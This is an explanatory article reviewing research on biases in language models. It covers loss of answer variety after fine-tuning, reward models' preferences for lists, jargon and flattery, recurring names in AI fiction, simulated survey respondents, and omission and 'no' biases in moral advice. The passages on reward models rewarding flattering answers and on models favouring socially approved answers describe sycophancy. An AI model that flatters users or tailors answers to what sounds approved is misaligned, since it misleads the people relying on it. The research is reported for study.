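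The stage at which models lose variety differs between model families. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured variety in poems written by Tulu 3, a series of models built on Llama-3.1-70B. On a scale where 100% is the greatest possible variety, the base model scored 45.4%, the model after SFT 20.8%, and the model after DPO 10.8%. DPO roughly halved the variety that remained after SFT, whereas it reduced variety only a little in OLMo's Think. The loss also depends on the task. According to Skobelev and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF reduced variety in summaries, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference in instruction following.

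Larger models can lose more variety in their writing when they are trained into assistants. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families with their released assistant versions. They asked each model for stories and labelled features such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. The stories' variety increased with model size among the base models but generally decreased with size among the assistants.

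Springer and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to narrow fine-tuning data, which a larger model can imitate more closely. In their training runs, the models that fitted the fine-tuning data best wrote the least varied stories, and adding examples reduced variety further. More data increased variety in the survey models that Skobelev and colleagues trained, but those models learned from the answers of thousands of real people.

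Their remedy separates choosing what to write about from writing it. During pre-training, a short description of each document's topic and other features precedes the document. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to write from a description without changing how it chooses descriptions. On the story test, this closed about 85% of the gap between a 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base model.

The prompt format may also make answers less varied. Assistants receive prompts in a template whose markers separate the user's words from the model's. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers make answers to open-ended requests more alike, even at a high temperature. Karouzos and colleagues tested a different part of the format by making Think answer without first writing out its reasoning. Its answers became less accurate but, on most tasks, no more varied, so the researchers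 concluded that the loss of variety was in the model's weights. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) supports that conclusion. It restored some of the base model's layers in fine-tuned models from three families, which made answers to open-ended questions more varied with little loss of accuracy.

### A taste for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues argue that the people who rate answers partly cause mode collapse through typicality bias, a preference for familiar text for its own sake. Psychologists have long found that people like things more when they have seen them before, and judge text to be truer when it is easy to read. If raters share this bias, preference training will push a model towards its most predictable answers.

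To test for it, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, then measured the per-token probability that a base model assigned to each answer. The more probable answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. This held for two different base models.

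Their model of the reward adds this taste to an answer's true quality:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π₀(y)

where α is the strength of the taste and π₀ is the starting model. Substituting this reward into the best solution for RLHF gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) / β)

The raters' taste widens the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good answers, which would otherwise stay as it was in the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives two equally good jokes probabilities of 60% and 40%. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the trained model tells the first joke 92% of the time. Training has amplified a mild human bias into a strong one, even if no rater would ask for the same joke twice.

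Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. These figures can't be used directly in the formula because they are based on the average probability per token and HelpSteer's rating scale, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer and the reward model's scale. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clearer answer may be both more helpful and more predictable, in which case raters who reward clarity would seem to reward familiarity.

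Typicality bias also can't explain most of the loss of variety in Tulu 3. The model lost 34.6 points by the end of DPO, 24.6 of them during SFT, before it had trained on anyone's choices between answers. The raters' bias may explain part of the remaining 10.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also propose a way around the problem that needs no training. A model that gives the same joke every time may still be able to produce many others when prompted for several. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for a set of answers and the probability of each. They reason that the most typical response to such a request is a distribution of answers similar to the one learned in pre-training.

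Models asked directly to name an American state mostly gave a few large ones, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for states with probabilities, its average figures were close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open collection of training text. Asking for probabilities therefore recovers the skew already in web text rather than an even spread.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. After DPO, Tulu 3 kept about two thirds of the base model's variety with verbalized sampling, compared with 24% with direct requests.

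| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that asking for probabilities, as verbalized sampling does, had little benefit over simply asking for all possible answers. They scored each set of answers by adding up the quality of the distinct ones and dividing by the best possible total. With 200 answers to each open-ended question, Llama 8B scored 26.1% with the plain request and 25.5% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. GPT-4o scored 24.8% and 17.5%, respectively. Adding probabilities helped Llama slightly in one version of the test, on simple questions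 with a fixed set of answers.

The two results are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues asked for only five poems, stories or jokes at a time and measured how different they were, not how many good answers they covered. Together, the results suggest that much of the improvement comes from asking for a list. But in the same tests by Liu, Xu and colleagues, answers in long lists were up to two thirds shorter than answers given singly, and were of lower quality on average.

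Asking a model for a list recovers part of the lost variety, though Springer and colleagues found that it still left assistants well short of their base models. The partial recovery in these experiments counts against Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that nothing done at the time of use can fix the loss. They had tested only removing written reasoning.

### What reward models prefer

Reward models can also favour features of an answer that people care about less. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. Ordinary answers often differ in several ways at once (a longer one often contains more information), so to isolate each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to add it, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions were rewritten, so any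 side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

Researchers made 100 pairs for each feature, collected three human judgements on each pair and took the majority view. They tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a large collection of preference data. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about half if they had chosen at random.

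The preference for lists is the strongest of these, but people largely shared it. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, fewer than for any other feature. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs and chose the worse version much more often than people did. People and reward models chose the flattering version about equally often, but disagreed on about 40% of the pairs.

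To find the source of these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs. In pairs where only one answer had the feature, raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. They may have chosen answers with jargon because experts use it in good answers, but a reward model can learn to reward the jargon itself. People liked jargon much less in the rewritten pairs, where it added no knowledge.

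The way the researchers counted preferences also makes a small lean look large, because they recorded which version got the higher score but not by how much. Suppose a reward model has learned exactly the 54.4% lean towards jargon. If two answers are otherwise identical, it will score the jargon version slightly higher every time, which counts as a 100% preference. The size of the score gap matters in preference training, so these percentages overstate how much a small lean would affect a language model.

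To try to fix this, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and added the new pairs to the reward models' training with the other answer still marked as preferred. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with the largest improvements for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The method always trains a reward model to favor a feature less, and these models already favored lists about as much as people did and flattery slightly less.

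### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

Published checkpoints are not enough to separate the influence of the base model from that of the fine-tuning data, because each base model is usually fine-tuned on its own data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky took two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of instructions that developers had used to fine-tune them, and trained each model on each set. They repeated all four combinations with three random seeds. A seed controls chance details such as the order of the examples, so differences between seeds show how much a result varies by chance.

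They measured 32 cognitive biases by comparing answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one designed to trigger the bias. To test for anchoring, for example, the neutral prompt asked what share of a budget to allocate, while the other prompt first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%. A score of 1 means the strongest possible shift in the expected direction, 0 means no shift, and −1 means the strongest shift the other way.

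Scores for some biases varied between seeds from near zero to much higher, so a difference between one base model and one fine-tuned copy could be due to chance rather than training. Averaging over the seeds gave a more stable pattern, and models fine-tuned from the same base model had more similar patterns than models fine-tuned on the same data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

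The researchers conclude that cognitive biases come mainly from pre-training. They have good evidence that the base model matters more than the choice of instructions, but the groups overlapped heavily. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how cleanly the models separate into groups, grouping by base model scored only 0.10, and grouping by instructions scored 0.03.

Some of the biases were also barely visible before fine-tuning. One test measured whether the believability of a conclusion affects a model's judgement of a logically valid argument. OLMo scored 0.04 before fine-tuning and −0.32 after it, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. When the fine-tuning data was swapped, most models still showed a bias in the direction typical of their base model. Fine-tuning thus made the bias visible, but something in the base model determined its direction.

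The cause need not be the text, since OLMo and T5 also differ in size and internal design. The main runs also used LoRA, which limits how far fine-tuning can move a model from its base, but the Llama 2 and Mistral versions did not use it.

### The lighthouse keeper called Elias

It can be hard to tell a new bias from an inherited one, as with character names in AI-written fiction. Chatbots keep using a few names that human authors rarely choose. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) reports that Claude tends to pair an Elena with a Marcus, while GPT models often name a character Elara Voss. Earlier writers had looked for sources for the names, and one suggested that "Voss" came from Lilian Voss, a character in the game *World of Warcraft*. Such guesses are hard to check when the training data is secret.

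In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, using five versions of the request "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Half contained a lighthouse, and more than a quarter contained someone called Elias. They then counted the same words in 2,700 recent novels and in the training data of OLMo 3, which they could search. The table gives occurrences per million words.

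| Word | Novels | Fiction in pre-training data | Fiction in post-training data | Stories by the four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

The bias looks new compared with novels or web text, because its source is in the post-training data, which few developers publish. Of the 78,958 stories in that data, 3,053 used at least one of the 11 words. The bias is much stronger in the models' own stories, where the name Elias is 46 times as common as in the post-training fiction and lighthouses are about 300 times as common.

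About three quarters of the post-training stories derive from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, so another model probably wrote many of them. If so, OLMo got the lighthouse keeper from an earlier model, and nobody has yet found any human writing that the character came from.

It is unclear why so few stories have so much influence. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from the adult content and copyrighted characters that fill many of the other stories, leaving the lighthouse as a safe choice. The words also became more common in the later stages, appearing in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% for DPO and 10.9% for RL. The DPO figure covers only the stories marked as better. Counting the rejected stories too would show whether stories with lighthouses were more likely to be marked as better.

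A simpler explanation is that most of the training stories answer specific requests, such as fan fiction about a named character, while the test asked for any story at all. Suppose only 1,000 of the 78,958 stories answered a request like the test's, and 500 of those were set in a lighthouse. A model that matched its data perfectly would then set half of its test stories in lighthouses, although those 500 stories are only 0.6% of the training stories. Retraining the model without the 3,053 stories would test their influence most directly.

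It might also produce a different favourite. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) studied 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages and found that banning the usual names made the models repeat other ones. The bans also more than halved the share of names that real people have. The training stories may explain why the models favour Elias, but something more general makes them favour one name at all.

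Mozo Quesada and colleagues got much better results with a different method, in which each model wrote its story with blanks for the names, then suggested several sets of names with probabilities. A separate program kept count of the names already used and favoured sets with less common ones. The chance that two characters drawn at random shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Most of the improvement came from the blanks and the suggestions, before the program began counting.

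## Surveys that put the same questions to models and to the public

The human baseline is much better for opinions than for character names, because survey organisations have asked large samples of the public the same questions for decades. Researchers can put those questions to a language model and compare the answers.

### How the comparison works

Some researchers ask a model the question alone and treat the answer as the model's own opinion. Others first give it a profile, such as a married German woman of 45 with a job and a degree, and have it answer as that person. Repeating this for every respondent in a real survey produces a "silicon sample". A third approach, used in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), is to ask models to estimate what percentage of a group chose each option.

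With the first two approaches, researchers either read the probability the model gives to each option's letter or count the answers it writes. The counts also depend on the decoding settings.

A model can match the public's average answer without reproducing the range of the public's answers. If a fifth of the public choose each point on a scale from 1 to 5, the average is 3. A model that answers 3 every time has the same average, even though four fifths of the public chose a different answer.

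Averages can also hide errors about groups. In the invented example below, three groups of equal size say whether most people can be trusted.

| Share answering "yes" | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real survey | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 5% | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Model C | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

All three models get the overall figure right. Model A removes the differences between groups, Model B exaggerates them, and Model C mixes up two of the groups.

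### Do models represent the public or take sides?

The case for silicon samples began with GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) gave it thousands of profiles of real participants in American surveys and had it predict how each person voted in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Its predictions correlated with the participants' own answers at between 0.90 and 0.94. The researchers concluded that the model contains the outlooks of many groups and that a profile can elicit the matching one, a property they named "algorithmic fidelity".

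Voting is an easy test, because the profiles included party and ideology, which strongly predict how people vote. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo a harder test, using profiles from the American National Election Studies and asking about its feelings towards social and political groups. Its average answers were close to the public's, but its answers varied too little and were often related to people's characteristics in the wrong way.

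A model's answers may also match the public's because it was trained on published polls. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tested simulated copies of individual respondents. One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, a question that pollsters ask constantly, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The survey company Verasight, which published the study, has an interest in the result, but the difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions is harder to attribute to that interest.

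*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to about 1,500 Pew Research Center survey questions with those of 60 American demographic groups. The models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change. Base models' answers were closest to those of moderates, people on lower incomes, Protestants and Roman Catholics. RLHF could move a model's answers towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The models represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly.

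### The test for machine bias

A model's answers can differ greatly from the public's without favouring anyone. The first draft of the paper by Boelaert and colleagues, quoted in the French reading notes *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), uses "social bias" only for a model that consistently favours the position of the same person or group, so a large error on one question doesn't qualify.

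*Population Fidelity* (Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) describes the test that Boelaert and colleagues devised and repeats it using the original files. The human answers came from 26,981 World Values Survey respondents in Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States, in three waves between 1995 and 2018. The four questions were about happiness, position on a left-right scale, attendance at religious services and whether most people can be trusted.

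Boelaert and colleagues grouped the respondents by country, wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They merged rare profiles until every group had at least 20 people, which left 687 groups (639 for the left-right question, which was missing from one Russian wave). They tested GPT-3, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. Each prompt was written as an interview with the respondent's answers to questions such as age, sex and schooling already filled in, and the model had to supply the next answer.

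They measured error with the normalised Earth Mover's Distance, which counts a miss by one step on a scale as less serious than a miss by three:

nEMD(p, q) = (|P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |P₍K₋₁₎ − Q₍K₋₁₎|) / (K − 1)

K is the number of options, and Pₖ and Qₖ are the shares of people and of model answers that fall in the first k options. Suppose 30% of a group are very happy, 50% quite happy, 15% not very happy and 5% not at all happy, while the model's answers are split 10%, 80%, 10% and 0%. The running totals differ by 20, 10 and 5 points, so the distance is 0.12. Boelaert and colleagues grade distances from "very good" to "very bad", with thresholds at 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30.

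Most of the models' predictions were mediocre or worse. A simple statistical model that predicted each group's answers from its demographics did better, and randomly shuffled survey answers did only slightly worse.

The models also varied their answers too little between profiles. On happiness, the typical distance between two groups was 0.115 in the survey but 0.033 in Mixtral's probabilities. Chance inflates the survey figure because the groups average only 39 people. With the shares in the example above, two groups of that size with identical views would typically measure about 0.06 apart. The rest of the survey distance reflects a real difference between groups, most of which Mixtral did not reproduce.

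To see if the errors favoured any group, Boelaert and colleagues tested whether the size of a group's error depended more on who its members were or on how far their real answers lay from the model's average answer to that question. The distance mattered more in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question, and in the best cases it explained 93 to 95% of the variation in error.

An invented example shows how this produces a bias that changes direction from one question to the next. A model estimates that 80% of any group are happy and 30% trust most people. The actual figures are 80% and 60% for students, and 60% and 30% for pensioners. The model's estimates match the students' figure on happiness and the pensioners' on trust, so it appears to represent a different group on each question, although it has adopted neither group's outlook.

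The 95% figure mostly restates the low variance. If a model gave every group the same answer, each group's error would be its distance from that answer, so distance would explain 100% of the variation by definition. The claim that the direction is random rests on a comparison of only four topics. If a model had a real lean that appeared on three out of four topics on average, all four tested topics would point the same way only about a third of the time. The test can therefore rule out a strong, uniform lean toward one group but could easily miss a moderate one.

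Da Silva and colleagues reproduced the published results from the archived answers and also ran Mixtral again. The errors from letter probabilities were nearly the same as before, but the average error from written answers rose by 0.052 on religious attendance and fell by 0.135 on trust. The new run used a compressed copy of the model and different software, so technical choices can shift the error by more than an entire quality band.

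### Answer order and labels

These comparisons assume that the option a model chooses depends on what the question asks. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested that assumption on 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a government survey about facts such as sex, health insurance and employment, and compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

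People split more evenly on some of these questions than on others. About half answer "female" when asked their sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. Each model split its answers about as evenly on one question as on another, which suggested that the content of the question made little difference.

The letters made a large difference. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked each question with the options in every possible order, or a large sample of orders, and measured

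A-bias = average probability of the option labelled A − 1 / number of options

A model that responds only to content would score zero for A-bias, the tendency to choose the option labelled A. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer tended to give the same letter every time. Instruction-tuned models were about as biased as base models. The preference remained when A was not first in the list, so it differs from people's habit of choosing options near the top and is new relative to human survey behaviour.

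Averaging a model's answers over all orders of the options cancels the effect of the letters. In the paper's illustration, a model answering the question about giving birth gives A 82% and B 11% when "Yes" is option A, and A 80% and B 15% when "No" is option A. After rescaling each pair to 100% and averaging, "Yes" gets 52%. That figure results from the model favoring A in both orders, and is not an estimate that half the population had a baby last year.

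After this correction, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question, regardless of model size. The instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to people's, but they were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model that splits evenly on every question will appear to represent whichever group is most divided. If one group splits 55/45 on a question and another 90/10, a model at 50/50 is 5 points from the first and 40 from the second. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the surveys that Santurkar and colleagues had used. Within their categories, moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Roman Catholics gave the answers closest to an even split. Widowed people and those over 65 were furthest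 from it. One can therefore predict which groups base models seemed to represent without knowing anything about the models' training data.

The explanation fits the base models better than the larger assistants. Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 assistants did not follow the pattern when the options were in their original order, and did so only after the correction. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberal and wealthy groups after RLHF could also be an artefact of option order and labels, but they have less evidence for this.

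Order effects persisted in later models, though in a different form. In 2025, Rupprecht and colleagues ran more than 167,000 simulated interviews and found that all nine of their models favoured the last option. Larger models were generally more robust. In the controlled experiments with opinion mixtures, models had also partly learned option numbers instead of opinions. Da Silva and colleagues kept the original prompts, with the options in a fixed order, so such biases may account for some of the errors in their 2026 models.

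*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report on simulated copies of respondents, found that the simulations estimate public opinion poorly. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that they present some answers as nearly universal, so "near-random" no longer describes the problem well.

Overconfidence can also create a false resemblance. A model that answers "yes" 100% of the time is 10 points from a group that splits 90/10 and 45 points from one that splits 55/45. Researchers who compared it with the earlier 50/50 model would mistake the change in confidence for a shift from the second group's views to the first's.

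### Too little difference within groups, too much between them

Da Silva and colleagues put the four questions to six open models with between 2 and 31 billion parameters and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Counting fine-tuned versions, the Mixtral runs and both ways of collecting answers, they had 164 sets of results. They gave each set three scores:

- **Accuracy** is 1 minus the average nEMD between the model and the survey across groups.
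- **Adaptability** compares the typical distance between two groups in the model with that in the survey. It is 1 if they are equal, and 0.5 if the model's is half or double the survey's.
- **Structure** is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, with negative values counted as 0. It is high when the pairs of groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the model.

The median accuracy was 0.83. A forecaster who ignored the profiles and predicted the survey's average for every group would score between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question, and would match or beat the models in 157 of the 164 cases. The median structure score was only 0.06.

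Low variance was common but not universal in the newer models. Of 52 sets of results from models that da Silva and colleagues had not fine-tuned, 43 had too little difference between groups and nine had too much. Those nine were all on religious attendance or trust, and only one had a structure score above 0.1, which means the models were mostly distinguishing between the wrong groups.

The structure score uses the distances between groups but ignores their direction. In the example with three groups, a model that reversed the survey, with 80%, 50% and 20%, would score a perfect 1. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model matches the public, and the models' low scores are more informative because even reversed answers would have scored well. Chance differences between small groups also lower the score, so even an ideal model would fall short of 1.

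Other researchers report the opposite error, in which models overestimate how well a person's identity predicts their attitudes. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, 2026) compared four models with the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey and found a large overestimate for nearly every combination of question and group. The Pew simulations also exaggerated differences between demographic groups.

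Part of the conflict may come from what the profiles contain. Boelaert and colleagues' profiles did not include party or ideology. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) simulated American voters using profiles that included both, and found that those two details accounted for most of the profile's effect on the answers. A model may barely respond to "married" or "retired" but respond far too strongly to "Republican".

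A model can also exaggerate the differences between groups while understating the disagreement within them. Suppose 85% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans support a gun law, but a model reports 99% and 5%. The gap between the parties has grown from 50 points to 94, and the chance that two randomly chosen Democrats disagree has fallen from about 26% to 2%. These answers would look like stereotyping to someone comparing the parties and like uniformity to someone comparing Democrats with one another.

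In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models lost the disagreement inside groups, which the researchers call "flattening". The models also tended to portray groups as outsiders imagine them instead of as their members describe themselves. Online text rarely records who wrote it, so a model has trouble separating what a group's members write from what others write about them. This misportrayal is a bias inherited from outsiders.

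Wang and colleagues regard both faults as inherent in how developers currently train models. That claim is too strong for flattening, because the survey models that Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned gave answers nearly as varied as people's.

The Pew report also counts against the claim that errors have no consistent direction. Its simulations were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults, and the Pew Research Center says earlier studies found that AI has more trouble with Republican views than with Democratic ones. A model that misrepresents the same group across many topics has something close to what Boelaert and colleagues call a social bias. Their experiment was poorly suited to detecting this because it used four questions, only one of them political, and its profiles did not include party.

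### Wording, social desirability and fine-tuning

Differences in how the questions were worded may explain some of the random variation between topics. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer from "no" to "yes" when a question was paraphrased without changing its meaning. Rupprecht and colleagues found that all nine models they tested were sensitive to paraphrasing. If so, that variation would have appeared even among questions on a single topic.

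Boelaert and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by varying the prompting strategy, the temperature and the wording, which they changed by translating questions into another language and back. The objection weakens the idea that a model has one fixed answer per topic, because the answer may depend on the exact wording. But it does little to support the view that models represent particular groups. If a paraphrase can reverse a model's answer, the model does not consistently match any group's position on that question.

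Social desirability is a more serious challenge because it pushes errors in a predictable direction. People adjust their survey answers towards what others approve of, and models may do so more strongly. Chapala and colleagues used three assistants to simulate 5,441 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, with ten questions on subjects such as refugees, gun regulation and health insurance. The models gave the socially approved answer more often than people had, amplifying a bias already present in the human answers.

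Nine of the ten questions had a clearly approved answer, and left-leaning respondents preferred that answer on all nine. A model that only avoids giving offence would therefore look left-wing on all of these topics. Chapala and colleagues suspect the cause is post-training, in which developers teach models not to express stereotypes, but the study included no base models.

To reduce the models' bias towards approved answers, the study used more neutral wording and asked what "this respondent" would think. This brought the answers closer to the survey for two of the three models. Telling the models to reason analytically or to be sincere had no systematic benefit. Most of the gains varied too much across questions to show that they would hold for new ones. The most reliable change was the third-person phrasing on its own, which reduced the bias in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini.

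Machine bias still holds after this challenge, but for a narrower range of questions. Errors may scatter on questions about happiness and religious attendance, and lean towards the approved answer on more politically charged topics such as refugees or gun laws. Even on those topics, rewording the questions partly reduced the lean, which suggests that some of it comes from how a model responds to being asked directly rather than from a settled view.

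Fine-tuning on survey data is the most promising response, but the results depend on what the data contains. Skobelev and colleagues trained on the answers of real individuals. Da Silva and colleagues instead built on an earlier system called CultureLLM, taking 50 questions from the World Values Survey, adding paraphrases, and pairing each with a single target answer derived from the national results for Germany or Mexico. The four test questions were not in the training data.

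The Mexican training moved the models' average answers closer to the average of the Mexican groups, but it did not improve the overall score, which combines accuracy, adaptability and structure. Differences between groups shrank, and median adaptability within each target country fell from 0.75 to 0.50 in Germany and from 0.62 to 0.42 in Mexico, while structure barely changed. This is to be expected, since the training data gave only one correct answer per country and so contained no sign that Mexicans disagree. In a smaller comparison on one model, training on the full distribution of answers preserved more of the differences.

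Even data from individuals may not fix the errors about groups. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), the best version of a simulator fine-tuned on a small pilot survey had a distribution error of 0.17 for all respondents together, but 0.27 for conservatives and 0.31 for liberals. Smaller groups give noisier estimates, which may explain some of the difference, but errors in opposite directions can also cancel when researchers pool the groups.

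There is therefore stronger evidence that fine-tuning corrects the low variance in machine bias than that it corrects the errors, which run in random directions. Only tests on new questions could show whether it corrects those errors too.

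## Psychology experiments that give people and models the same task

Psychologists measure bias by giving people two versions of a task that differ only in a feature that shouldn't matter, and treating the difference between the answers as the bias. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, and researchers can give a model the same two versions. Suppose 50% of people recommend an operation when a leaflet gives its survival rate, and 40% when it gives the matching death rate. A model whose recommendation rate drops from 90% to 60% has an amplified bias, one that drops from 70% to 68% has almost none, and one that rises from 40% to 50% has a reversed bias.

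People and models given identical materials may still not be doing the same task. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same questions, options and rating scales that people had seen in earlier studies. This also fixed the order and labels of the options, which can change a model's answer even when people ignore them. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about those judgements could no longer be accepted.

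### Inaction and the word "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies of moral advice, three of them with new samples of people. The first compared 285 people from a representative American sample with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. The materials, described in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), were thirteen moral dilemmas and nine collective action problems. The dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, set the greater good against a moral rule. The collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought, set the greater good against self-interest.

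The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. In the moral dilemmas, they usually endorsed doing nothing, more often than people did. Here the models amplified a human bias that psychologists call omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by not acting.

A question such as "Do you leave the meeting to help your roommate?" cannot isolate omission bias, because answering "no" also means doing nothing. Asking "Do you stay in the meeting?" reverses the meaning of "no". If the story is changed so that the meeting has not begun and you are already sitting with your roommate, helping requires no action. The table shows how often an invented model recommends helping in the four versions.

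| | Helping requires action | Helping requires no action |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" means helping | 40% | 80% |
| "No" means helping | 60% | 100% |

The model recommends helping 40 percentage points more often when helping requires no action, and 20 percentage points more often when recommending it means answering "no". Either bias could exist without the other.

In the second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues found both biases in models. Most models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip with the wording of the question. According to an earlier version of the paper, GPT-4o was the exception. People showed no such bias. The third study had 491 participants and used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, opposite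 wordings changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7.

Inaction had an even larger effect on the models. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

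The paper's title calls these biases "amplified", which fits the omission bias in the first study. Dolan reports that people showed neither bias in the everyday dilemmas, so both look new there. The same bias can therefore count as amplified or new depending on which stories are used for the comparison with people.

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version tuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases. The base model didn't, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. The base model's result is weak evidence on its own, because base models often split their answers evenly whatever the question, in which case the wording can't affect them. Centaur's result is more informative because Centaur had learned from people's responses. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come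 from tuning models as chatbots, although they tested this in only one family of models.

A model that answers "no" to both "Do you leave the meeting?" and "Do you stay?" contradicts itself, but it is not obvious how preference training would correct this. A rater who sees only one of the two answers can find a well-argued "no" reasonable.

### What a yes-or-no answer combines

A lean towards "no" can itself have several causes. The model may tend to reject what the question proposes, to produce the word "no", or to pick the option printed last. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these in ten newer models, using 20 established dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. The basic measure compares two forms of a question:

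b = p₊ − p₋

Here p₊ is the chance that the model endorses the option with better overall consequences when that means answering "yes", and p₋ is the chance that it does so when that means answering "no". A model that always answers "no" scores −1, and a model that responds only to the dilemma scores 0.

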